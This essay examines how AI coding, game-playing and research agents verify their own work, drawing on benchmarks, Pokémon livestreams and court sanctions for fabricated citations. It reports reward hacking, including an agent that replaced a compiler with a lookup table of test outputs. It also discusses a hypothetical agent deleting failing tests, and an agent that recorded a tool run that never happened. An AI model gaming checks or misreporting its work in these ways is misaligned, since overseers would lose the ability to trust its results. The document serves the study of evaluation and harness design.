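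Even so, the compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, with GCC's help on one of them. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and called it "a competent textbook implementation". Carlini was uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally checked, because it is easy to assume that the work is finished once the tests pass.

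### Passing the tests without meeting the specification

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind when it independently tested the compiler on 46 basic tests and 299 more demanding ones. The compiler passed 97.8% of the basic tests and 83.3% of the demanding ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones that a C compiler should reject, such as a program that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The torture tests check only that valid programs work, so an agent could pass all of them without building the checks that reject invalid programs.

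SpecBench describes the compiler as 186,000 lines of code written under continuous human supervision, while Carlini reports 100,000 lines and agents working without active human intervention. Carlini planned to let Claude keep working on the code, so it may have grown, but the two descriptions of supervision are harder to reconcile.

SpecBench was mainly designed to test coding agents on 30 tasks, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run a set of visible tests, most of which cover one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine those features. Both sets are based on the same written specification, which warns the agent that users will combine features.

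In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups. A hidden test might combine all three by joining a table of employees to a table of departments, grouping the result by department and keeping only some of the groups. One agent wrote separate code for each feature. Its program passed every visible test, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join, and the program passed only 35% of the hidden tests.

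Instead of writing a compiler, another agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, saved the outputs in a table, and wrote a program that looked up the right output for each one. An outer loop was generating many versions of the program and keeping the one with the best score on the visible tests. An earlier version was a genuine compiler, but the lookup table scored higher.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
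|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler, rejected by the outer loop | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table, selected by the outer loop | 97% | 0% |
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| Carlini's compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The agent and the loop around it did what the visible tests rewarded. AI researchers call this reward hacking: scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues measure reward hacking by the difference between the visible and hidden scores. This measure is a little misleading because the hidden tests are harder, so an honest agent that can't combine the features would also show a gap. They found that deliberate cheating was rare and that programs with poorly connected features were much more common.

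Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so today's best models might do better than those tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

Adding more tests had mixed results. When the agents could see tests that combined database features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task, the same approach increased the gap by 25 points, perhaps because the agents struggled to satisfy so many conflicting demands in closely connected code, even when the tests showed what they had missed.

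In an earlier version of the study, the researchers had the model review its own work for signs of reward hacking. One set of tasks was to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the program ran faster by itself but did not speed up the larger job it was part of. A review after each apparent improvement reduced the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a set of scheduling and packing problems, the rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8% after the same kind of review was added. The review included no new tests, so the model still had only the misleading score to work with.

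### When the test itself is wrong

Tests can also reject good work. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic software tasks, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. In July it withdrew the recommendation. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

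An automated filter flagged 286 tasks that might have problems. AI agents then inspected those tasks and ran their tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the full set). Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so neither could find broken tasks that the filter had missed.

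OpenAI describes four main kinds of fault. Each would affect an agent differently if its work had to pass the test.

| Fault | Likely effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| The test requires details that the instructions never mention | It rewrites working code to match them |
| The instructions omit a requirement that the test enforces | It can learn the requirement only from a failure message |
| The test covers too little of the task | It stops with an incomplete solution |
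| The instructions contradict the test or point to the wrong behaviour | It has to choose between following them and passing |

A separate audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written. Some tests required the exact class names the original programmers had used, so an agent could write a good solution and fail because it chose a different name.

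The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must also have passed broken tasks worth at least 10 percentage points. It may have written incomplete solutions that passed weak tests, or already been exposed to the original programmers' work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

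The faults arise partly because open-source programmers wrote the tests to check particular changes, often after long discussions that the agent never sees. A test that served its original purpose may therefore be unreliable for checking a different solution. The audit doesn't show how often faulty tests mislead agents in ordinary use, because SWE-bench Pro applies its tests to finished work. But a company that gives an agent its existing tests is reusing them in much the same way, so it would be sensible to check some of them first.

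### Formal proof and the meaning of a specification

A test checks particular inputs, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. A formal proof can cover every possible input. Programmers write a statement and its proof in a language a computer can read, and a program checks whether the proof establishes the statement (Spiwack, 2026, *Are we formal proofs yet?*). Lean is one widely used program for this.

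Proof checking suits an agent's correction loop well because the checker reports any step that fails in the agent's proof, and the agent can then try again. The result doesn't depend on how long or persuasive the agent's explanation is. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* argues that adding more tests cannot close the gap between passing and being correct, and that proofs are the strongest practical alternative. The proof must still refer to an explicit formal specification, and a mistake in that specification can go undetected.

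For the encryption function, a programmer might ask the agent to prove that decrypting any encrypted word gives back the original. The agent can prove this for a shift of four, and also for a shift of 12, as long as decryption moves the letters back by 12. It can even prove it for a shift of zero, which leaves the word unencrypted. All three proofs are valid because the statement doesn't specify the size of the shift.

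The programmer could instead require each letter to move exactly four places, returning to "a" after "z". The checker will then reject a program that moves letters 12 places. But if the programmer types 12 in the specification by mistake, the agent can prove that the wrong program meets it, and the checker will accept the proof. Somebody has to read the formal statement and confirm that it expresses what they want.

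This limit also matters in larger projects. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption and secure communication tools. The checker proved 49,280 statements about the code, and the paper estimates that the work required 20 to 40 times less supervision than comparable verification by hand. For selected components, the proofs showed that the software did what its specification required. For the rest, they showed only that it had no run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of a list. A program without such errors can still encrypt a message incorrectly. Philipp found that the checker was not enough on its own because it could not detect some defects.

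A person can check the encryption function's specification in a few seconds. A specification for a C compiler would have to define what every valid program means and which programs the compiler must reject. If it left out the rules for rejecting programs, an agent could produce a valid proof for a compiler that accepts calls with too many arguments.

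## Agents that keep running without making progress

Tests can reject faulty work, but they have nothing to check when an agent has stopped working. Notes from Zero's *When Agent Loops Stop Moving* describes such an agent. The blogger entered it in an online hackathon and left it to run the whole project, including choosing an idea, building it, posting it on the forum and improving it in response to feedback. A "heartbeat" woke the agent at scheduled intervals to check the forum, build, save its code and write down lessons.

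At first the agent added interesting features. Later, each time it woke up, it checked the number of replies and the state of a poll, decided that nothing urgent had happened and reported HEARTBEAT_OK. The project had stopped improving, although nothing had crashed. The blogger eventually asked the agent what it had been doing, and it replied that it had done little besides quick status checks.

This is one person's report of one project, so it can't show how common the problem is. But it seems fairly clear that the agent made no progress because it had come to treat the job as checking whether anything had changed, and by that standard it succeeded every time. It described the problem accurately when asked, but the harness had no step for prompting it to do so, so the operator had to notice the problem.

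### Language models stuck in Pokémon

Long stalls are easier to trace in Pokémon games, which language models have been playing on public livestreams since 2025. The player explores towns and caves, solves puzzles, fights battles, and finally faces four strong opponents called the Elite Four, and a champion. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Anthropic employee David Hershey runs the Claude stream, and Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, runs the Gemini stream.

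*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang et al., 2026) reconstructs one of Gemini's stalls from August 2025. The agent was trying to reach a power plant. It opened the menu for Fly, a move that carries the player to a town, and wrote a tool to press the right buttons. It also saved a note telling itself to trust the tool's output. The harness would run the tool only if the agent entered "tool" in its list of buttons to press. The agent entered "Down" instead, so the harness pressed Down without running the tool. The agent recorded that the tool had run and had recommended Down, and it sent the same request 842 times.

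The agent was stuck for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. This ended when the cursor returned to Lavender Town, where the agent had started. The agent concluded that it had seen every destination and that the power plant wasn't one of them, so it closed the menu and walked. The cursor had presumably passed Lavender Town many times already, since the menu lists only about a dozen places.

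A mandatory self-assessment during the stall didn't help, even though it included an item on untested assumptions. The agent wrote that it was "mindful of confirmation bias" and decided that pressing the button more times would test its assumption.

*Mastering PokeGym* (2026), which covers a newer Pokémon game, calls this kind of stall an "unaware deadlock", in which the agent wrongly concludes that it is making progress. In an "aware deadlock", the agent recognizes that it is stuck but can't get out. Gemini reached an aware deadlock on a sloping road in Pokémon Blue. The slope pushes the player south, and Gemini had landed on a spot that was open only to the north. Walking out required faster button presses than the harness allowed. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, the agent tried for four hours before it thought of using Fly to leave.

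The agent ended both of those stalls itself. In several others, the developer stepped in.

| Stall | Length | What ended it or prevented a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fly menu | 1,003 turns, about 3.5 hours | The agent noticed that it had seen the whole menu |
| Sloping road | 4 hours | The agent thought of using Fly |
| Four boulder puzzles | Slow progress on the last two | The developer added a second Gemini instance for such puzzles |
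| Missing lift key | Not reported | The developer told the agent to talk to a character twice |
| Search for an item that isn't in the game | "many, many hours" | Before the next run, the developer told the model to ignore its knowledge of the game |

The item in the last row was tea. In Pokémon Blue a guard wants a drink from a vending machine, but in a later remake he wants tea, and Gemini had mixed up the two versions. *Gemini 2.5* describes how such a mistake can spread into the agent's goals and summaries, which the agent then keeps rereading and treating as facts.

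Progress depended on the model as well as the harness. In Pokémon Crystal, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 16,403 turns on the part of the game around a lighthouse. Gemini 3 Pro, in the same harness, also began by treating the pits in the lighthouse as dangerous, but it stepped into one after running out of safer ideas and found the way through. Claude improved too. *on getting unstuck* describes long stalls in a cave and an office building before a version of Claude completed the game, and credits both better tools and better models. According to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by 2026 Anthropic had reported that Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed with a minimal harness that supplied only screenshots. The stalls of 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, but they still show which errors agents corrected themselves and which people corrected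 for them.

### Human corrections built into the harness

Gemini's first run through Pokémon Blue took more than 800 hours (PC Gamer, *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*), and the developer kept changing the harness during the run. He limited the use of escape items and corrected glitches (The Decoder, *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*). Gemini also had trouble reading the screen, so the harness copied the text from the game's memory, a fix Breunig (2025) highlights in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*.

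In the project's FAQ, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), the developer denies cheating because his interventions improved the model's general reasoning and never gave specific hints, except about the lift key. That is a fair defence against the charge of giving away answers. But a person who sees an agent struggle with boulders and then adds a boulder specialist has detected the problem and supplied part of the repair. The correction depends on the operator, even though it takes the form of code and the agent pushes every boulder itself.

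For the second run, the developer wiped the agent's memory but kept the improved harness, and he promised not to intervene unless a system limitation left Gemini completely stuck. He wrote that it might take weeks before he judged a situation to be that bad, and that he would then fix the harness and restart the game. *Gemini 2.5* calls the second run fully autonomous, which is reasonable if it means that nobody helped during play. But the harness included the boulder specialist from the start, so the second run depended at design time on a correction made during the first. Restarting after a fix is good practice because it keeps run-time corrections separate from design-time dependence.

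The harness also had an automatic critic, another instance of Gemini that reviewed the recent play every 25 turns, looked for false beliefs and suggested what to do next. Its suggestions came from the same training data as the agent's mistakes, and *Gemini 2.5* lists the critic among the causes of the agent's fixations.

A critic may do better when a person has told it what to look for. *Research Notes*, a first-hand account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, describes models that tried to enter buildings from every side. Telling them that the door is at the bottom helped a lot. The experimenter also brought back a second model to give hints whenever the model playing the game seemed stuck. Without help, a model would sometimes waste 200 actions before it looked carefully, found the door and walked in.

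### A number that has to fall

Programmers can prove that a loop will end by finding a quantity that falls on every pass and can't fall forever, such as a whole number that never goes below zero. The computer scientist Robert Floyd published this method in 1967, and programmers now call the quantity a loop variant. For a loop that removes one item from a list on each pass, the length of the list is a variant, so if the list starts with 12 items, the loop can run at most 12 times.

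An agent's loop has no natural variant (a quantity that shrinks on every pass until the loop must end), because an attempt may achieve nothing. The harness can create one with a progress test, which checks whether the latest attempt brought the work measurably closer to its goal. Suppose 12 of a project's 40 tests fail, and the harness allows two passes in a row without improvement.

| Pass | Failing tests | Lowest so far (*m*) | Passes since the lowest fell (*s*) | 2*m* − *s* |
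|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 (stop) |

The quantity 2*m* − *s* is a variant, but the number of failing tests isn't, since it stays at 4. A pass without improvement raises *s* by one, which lowers the quantity by one. A pass with improvement lowers 2*m* by at least two, and resetting *s* to zero adds back at most one. The quantity therefore falls on every pass, and the loop can't run more than 24 times whatever the agent does. In general, with *n* failing tests at the start and *p* passes allowed without improvement, the limit is *np*.

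The harness has to compare the number of failing tests after each pass with the lowest number so far. If it compared each pass only with the one before, an agent that alternated between 4 and 5 failing tests would seem to improve every second pass and could continue forever.

Osmani gives a similar rule for speeding up a web page. The agent must reach a target performance score and a target loading time. Each turn must improve at least one reported measure, and the agent must give up after two consecutive turns without improvement. As written, the rule might let the agent alternate indefinitely between turns that raise the score but slow loading and turns that do the reverse. Only Osmani's separate limit of ten turns guarantees that the agent stops.

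Suppose that on the third pass the agent deletes the four failing tests. The number of failing tests then goes 12, 7, 4, 0, which passes the progress test. The loop ends in apparent success, one pass earlier than it ended in failure when the agent left the tests in place. In Floyd's method, a variant shows only that a loop will end, and the programmer needs a separate proof that the result is right.

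Counting passing tests would expose the deletion, because the count goes 28, 33, 36, 36, with no increase in the last step. But the agent could then raise the count by adding trivial tests. The safest condition for success is therefore that the original 40 tests all run and pass, and that the agent cannot edit the test files.

A progress test can also stop an agent that is doing good work. For example, the last four failures might share a cause that takes three passes to remove, and the first two passes might show no progress. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on visual puzzles, including one in which the player paints a maze by sliding across it. The player can reach the last cells only by sliding over painted ones, so many necessary moves paint nothing. Late in the game, half of the valid moves in successful attempts painted new cells, compared with 15% in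 failed attempts.

Returning to an exact earlier position was a clearer warning sign. In that last stretch, it accounted for 30% of moves in failed attempts and 6% in successful ones. A harness could measure this rate, but the failed attempts may have involved harder mazes, so these figures don't give a threshold.

The hackathon agent had no useful measure of its progress. The reply counts measured other people's activity, so doing nothing looked reasonable when the forum was quiet. A count of features finished and tested would have been better, although the blogger would still have had to decide which features were worth building.

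### Five reasons to stop

A progress test is one of several stop conditions, the rules that end a loop.

| Reason to stop | What the rule detects | What it can wrongly stop | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified success | The stated check passes | Unfinished work that passes a weak check | Whoever writes the check |
| Budget | The run has used its turns, time or money | A long task that was going well | The operator or the harness developer |
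| Repeated action | The same request recurs within a few steps | Rerunning tests, waiting for a download, scrolling | The harness developer |
| No improvement | The chosen measure has stalled | Work that pays off late | Whoever chooses the measure and the number of passes |
| Missing information | The agent lacks a fact, a password or permission | Work for which the agent could have found the answer | Usually the model, within its instructions |

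The simplest rule is a budget that limits turns, time, retries or spending. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) warns that an agent can still loop indefinitely if no limit covers the path that feeds results back to the model. For example, a tool might give up after three failed connections. If the agent then calls the tool again, the tool's counter restarts at zero, so the limit never applies to the agent.

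Giving a stuck agent more steps doesn't necessarily help. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) ran small open models on desktop tasks. When they doubled the limit from 50 steps to 100, the success rate of one model, Qwen3-VL-30B, went from 35.3% to 35.4%.

A repeated-action rule can react much sooner. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose harness fingerprints each tool call by the tool's name and inputs, then looks for repeats among the last 20 calls. The harness catches a loop within three repetitions. Gemini's turns in the Fly menu took about 12 or 13 seconds each, so such a rule could have caught that stall in under a minute.

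Useful work can also be repetitive. A coding agent runs the same test command after every edit, and a rule that fingerprints only the command would mark that as a loop. Osmani suggests a version of the rule that also checks the result and stops the agent when a third try of the same command changes nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a separate rule for an agent whose state hasn't changed for several steps, which can catch an agent that varies its commands without making progress.

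Missing information is harder for an observer to recognise. In one Crystal puzzle, Gemini was stuck for days because it had skipped a conversation with the hint it needed. During the search for tea, Gemini was sure it knew what it was missing, but it was wrong. If it had stopped and asked for the tea, anyone who knew the game could have corrected it in a sentence.

Models that decide when to quit can also quit too early. In *LongPuzzleBench*, three of the weaker OpenAI models abandoned 56% to 69% of their sessions when they could act only through the screen.

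### How Claude Code decides whether to continue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command called /goal that combines several of these rules. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes how it works. The user writes a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean" (a lint step looks for common faults in code). Claude then starts work, and at the end of each turn a separate, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation so far. It returns one of three verdicts, each with a short reason:

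- If the condition is not yet met, Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance.
- If the condition is met, the goal ends as achieved.
- If the condition is impossible to meet, the goal ends as failed.

A fresh model therefore decides when the work is finished, which removes one conflict of interest. But this evaluator doesn't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what appears in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to name a check whose output Claude can display, and to state what must not change, such as the other test files. Osmani points out that the evaluator doesn't review the quality of the work. It also has to detect when a test result in the conversation predates the latest edit. Users who want a firmer check can write a script, called a Stop hook, that runs after each turn and decides whether Claude may stop.

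The budget is part of the written condition, for example "or stop after 20 turns". Claude reports how many turns it has used, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the limit has passed. To catch stalls, Claude Code also stops the loop and returns control to the user if Claude keeps answering the evaluator for several turns without using any tool. This basic test would not have caught the hackathon agent, which used its tools at every heartbeat to look up the reply counts.

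Some problems that Claude can't fix, such as a failed login or an exhausted credit balance, end the goal automatically. If a background task keeps the goal waiting for 30 minutes, Claude Code has Claude check whether the task is stuck, then repeats the check at longer intervals. In an idle session, Claude Code starts at most three of these checks before it waits for the user. Earlier versions had no such limit, so an idle session could keep waking itself up, much as the hackathon agent did.

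### Asking for help and trying something else

When the terminal agent's harness detects a loop, it can show the user the prompt "Allow / Break?". This is escalation, which means stopping and handing the problem to a person. Escalation saves time and money and may prevent damage, but it doesn't correct the error. If the user breaks the loop and explains what went wrong, the correction comes from the user.

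When an agent escalates a task to a person, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that it report what it finished, why it couldn't continue and what would help, and save its state so that the work can resume. A good report can save the person a lot of time, but the person still has to resolve the problem that stopped the agent.

A stop condition contributes to self-correction only if it triggers a different strategy and something then checks the result. A warning is often not enough to change the agent's strategy. Lee and Choi tested a harness that detected repetition and had the model write a reflection on how to recover. After this feedback, Qwen3-VL-30B repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases.

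They then built a harness that makes a stuck agent try something else. A simple script flags repeated actions, and the model checks whether it is stuck, so that useful repetition such as scrolling can continue. If it is stuck, the model proposes four possible actions, and the harness discards any that match the repeated ones. In one case, an agent kept pressing the paste shortcut although the clipboard was empty. One alternative it proposed was to type the web address directly.

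Breaking loops this way let some agents declare success too early. The full method therefore adds a second rule, under which the harness samples four more actions when the agent says it has finished and accepts the ending only if they all agree. With both rules, the success rate rose from 35.3% to 38.8%, or about 13 more tasks out of 361. The written warnings alone had raised it to 37.0%. Lee and Choi acknowledge that agreement among samples from one model isn't a reliable check of whether the task is complete, so the method is better at changing the agent's strategy than at checking its result.

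*LongPuzzleBench* had a reliable check, since a puzzle is either solved or not, but the agents rarely changed their strategy. In one game, the player frees wooden boards by moving screws into a few empty holes. If the holes fill up before a board comes loose, the level is lost, but the game shows no message and rejects every further move. Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 such dead ends. Without a hint, it recovered in 8. In most runs it assumed it had clicked in the wrong place. When the researchers told it that the level was lost, it recovered in 23.

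Agents that recovered, meaning they got back to a solvable board, usually then made it unsolvable again. Of the 45 recoveries that followed a hint, 34 led to a new dead end. Across all conditions and three models, none of the 153 continuations completed the level.

Notes about the failure didn't help either, although Reflexion relies on such notes. Zhang and colleagues gave some agents their own summary of the failed attempt and others the full history. After restarting, the agents tried the same plan again. None of the 126 retries succeeded, and 79% of those in the main experiment ended in exactly the same dead end. In all 24 summaries, the agents blamed a misplaced click or something they hadn't seen, and none mentioned that the holes had run out.

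Stronger models can do better, though slowly. On a hard level of the same game, GPT-6 Astra, which could also write and run code, reached the same dead end five times and solved the level on its eighth attempt. The study's one human player also lost the first attempt, then changed the opening moves and succeeded on the third. Astra corrected its own error, but a rule that stopped the agent after two attempts without improvement would have prevented it from doing so.

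Karten and colleagues tried to automate the larger changes that the Gemini developer had made by hand. In their system, a "refiner" regularly reads the agent's recent play and looks for navigation loops, failed tool calls and stalled goals. It then rewrites the agent's instructions, tools, helper agents and memory while the game continues. The same model serves as both player and refiner. Later play shows whether a change worked, and the refiner can repair a tool that still fails. The best navigation tools at first produced routes nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible route, but came within 10% of it early in the run.

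On the first part of Pokémon Emerald, the strongest Gemini model reached every milestone at a median cost of $130 with the refiner, and 98% of them for $215 with a basic harness. The weakest model, Flash-Lite, reached 20% of the milestones with the basic harness but only 3% to 13% with the refiner. Some settings had only three runs, but the drop for Flash-Lite suggests that a model has to be fairly capable before it can do the developer's job.

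## Research and writing agents that must read the source first

A harness can catch some stalled agents by counting repeated actions, but to find an invented quotation in a fluent legal brief, a person or program has to check the judgment itself. Since 2023, courts around the world have received many briefs with citations that language models invented, and the courts' rulings often record who found the errors and how.

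### A brief with 21 invented quotations

Sylvia Noland sued over unpaid wages and commissions, lost without a trial, and appealed. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, filed an opening brief containing 23 quotations from earlier cases. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of them were fabricated. Most of the cases existed but didn't contain the quoted words, and a few cases cited in his briefs didn't exist.

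Mostafavi told the court that he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and then run them through other AI platforms to check for errors. Mixon identifies those platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*. Mostafavi filed the enhanced briefs without reading them.

The judges discovered the fabrications before oral argument and ordered Mostafavi to explain. The opposing lawyers had answered the brief without noticing them, and apparently learned of them from that order. The court fined Mostafavi $10,000 and didn't let him file corrected briefs.

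Mixon, the court's managing attorney, concludes that "AI cannot verify AI". That seems too broad, because any person or program that searched the cited cases for the quoted words would have found them missing. Passing a draft from one model to another does not replace that search, especially since models often make the same mistakes.

Asking a model to fix the citations can fail in the same way. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that either misrepresented the original rulings or did not appear in them.

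In a New York trademark case, a lawyer received a list of the errors in his brief but still didn't correct them properly. Judge Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that a co-defendant's lawyer emailed Steven Feldman the faulty citations two days after he filed the brief. Fourteen of the brief's 60 cited cases didn't exist. Feldman's next submission attributed a false quotation to a real case, and a later one cited another case that didn't exist. He said he had put the original brief through three rounds of AI review, and blamed the review for introducing the errors. Failla didn't believe that explanation. In February 2026 she entered judgment against his client, and that October she awarded the lawyer who had reported the errors $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

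Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such rulings. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. By Vaquill's count, US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. People representing themselves account for more entries than lawyers do.

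We can't calculate an error rate from these figures because nobody knows how many lawyers used AI without incident. The figures also leave out fabrications that no court discussed, so the total number of fake citations in court filings is necessarily larger, as Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*.

### A gate for claims

A source-first gate requires an agent to open the relevant primary source and check a claim or action against it before proceeding. The phrase is a description, not an established term. The California Court of Appeal set much the same rule for lawyers when it wrote that no court paper should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified".

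One of Mostafavi's quotations shows how the gate's six steps work. The opposing side had asked the trial court for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The first judge refused because they had filed too late, but a second judge granted the request when they made it again. To argue that the second request was improper, the brief quoted two sentences from *Schimmel v. Levin*, a 2011 decision. According to the quotation, a party should not be allowed to repeat such a request without new facts or a change in the law, even if the court rejected the first one on procedural grounds.

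1. **List the claims.** The passage makes at least three: that the case exists, that the quoted words appear on pages 86 and 87, and that they support the argument.
2. **Locate a primary source for each.** For a court's words, the primary source is the court's own opinion. A summary, a news article or another model's account doesn't count.
3. **Open it.** The case is real and the citation leads to it. A gate that checked only whether cases exist would let the quotation through at this point.
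4. **Find the passage.** The quoted words aren't in the opinion, which never mentions summary judgment or the statute that governs it.
5. **Judge whether the passage supports the claim.** There is no passage to judge, so the claim fails.
6. **Pass, rewrite or withhold.** The agent can look for a different case and return to step 2. If it finds none, it has to withhold the claim.

Withholding a claim means removing the statement as well as the citation. Vaquill describes an Oregon case in which the lawyers deleted citations to fake cases but left the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a coverup.

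The quotation fitted Noland's situation almost perfectly, which might have been a warning. The California judges cite another court's observation that models are more likely to invent a case when few or no real ones match the request. If a lawyer asks for a decision supporting a rule no court has adopted, an invented one may match the request better than any real one.

Different errors fail at different steps. The examples below come from the California and New York rulings.

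| What the lawyer cited | What the source shows | Where the gate stops it |
|---|---|---|
| *Goldstine v. Liberty Mut. Ins. Co.*, on sanctions for false claims of hardship | The case appears to be an invention | Locating the source |
| *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.*, with a volume and page number | That page belongs to an unrelated criminal case | Opening the source |
| A quotation from *Mata v. Avianca* | The case is real, but the words come from an article about it | Finding the passage |
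| *Peake v. Underwood*, on penalties for repeating a motion | The penalties were for a frivolous pleading | Judging support |

The *Mata* quotation shows why the gate needs a primary source. A web search would have found the exact words in the article, so an agent that accepted any page containing them would have passed the quotation, even though the court never wrote it.

In a LawDistrict analysis of 3,609 documented errors, reported in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. A program that checks only whether cases exist would miss nearly half of these errors. Text search can catch false quotations, but detecting a misdescribed case requires a person or program that understands the opinion.

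Free tools can help with the first few steps. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes those the non-profit Free Law Project builds for comparing AI output with court records.

An agent can correct its own errors without a human operator if the harness runs all six steps and the agent can't skip them. Court filings are an exception because the rules require a person to take responsibility for the check. The California judges ruled that attorneys cannot delegate it to any form of technology. An agent can remove most of the bad citations before the lawyer sees the draft, but the lawyer still has to read the cases.

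### Three early methods

Researchers were trying to automate these checks before *Mata*, the first well-known court case, in June 2023. The models they used are long out of date, but the designs are still useful to compare.

RARR, which Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced in October 2022, starts from a finished draft. A language model writes questions that cover the draft's claims, and a search engine finds pages that might answer them. The model then compares each piece of evidence with the draft and, where they disagree, edits the draft as little as possible. The researchers measured how much of the edited draft the evidence supported and how much of the original text survived, since a program could remove all unsupported claims by deleting most of the draft.

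CRITIC, from Zhibin Gou and colleagues in 2023, also lets a model check its output with tools and revise it. For factual questions the tool is a search engine, and for mathematics it is a program that runs code. With ChatGPT, CRITIC raised scores on three sets of questions by an average of 7.7 points on F1, which here measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. When Gou and colleagues removed the tools and had the model criticise its answers from memory, the gains were small and some scores fell. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the evidence the tools provided, not from the instruction to check.

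In Chain-of-Verification, which Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues published later that year, the model checks its own answer without opening any sources. It drafts the answer, writes questions that would test it, answers them, and then revises the draft. In the better versions, it answers the questions without seeing the draft, so that it can't copy its own mistakes. On one set of questions that asked for lists, the share of correct items rose from 17% to 36%.

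Lists of this kind are among the easy-to-check tasks that Kamoi and colleagues identified. But the method relies on the model's memory, and a model is unlikely to have memorised pages 86 and 87 of *Schimmel v. Levin*. For a claim about pages like these, the questions can expose inconsistent answers, but they can't establish what the pages contain.

### Citation accuracy in deep-research agents

Many of today's agents have access to sources. A deep-research agent, for example, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. An early benchmark, *ReportBench* (2025), found that such agents from OpenAI and Google wrote more reliable reports than language models with only a search tool, though factual consistency still needed a lot of improvement.

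An agent that opens its sources can still cite them incorrectly. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on whether their links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant, and whether the pages supported the stated facts. The models consistently linked to working, relevant pages, but every provider's models did worst on whether the pages supported the facts. A reader who clicks on a few links and finds pages on the right topic may therefore trust the report too much.

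When the agents searched more deeply, the factual accuracy of their citations fell, while the other two measures stayed about the same. The researchers call this information overload and recommend that developers make agents understand each source better instead of covering more sources. A source-first gate fits that advice fairly well, since it compares one claim with one passage at a time.

Measurements of how often a cited page supports the claim vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two. In a 2025 benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks based on real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The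 two benchmarks used different tasks and scored citations differently, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that agents got worse.

Even at the better accuracy rates, a report's citations need a lot of checking. If 94% of citations are accurate, a report with 40 of them will have two or three bad ones on average. At 78%, it will have about nine. If errors were independent, the chance of having no bad citations would be only about 8% even at 94% accuracy (0.94^40).

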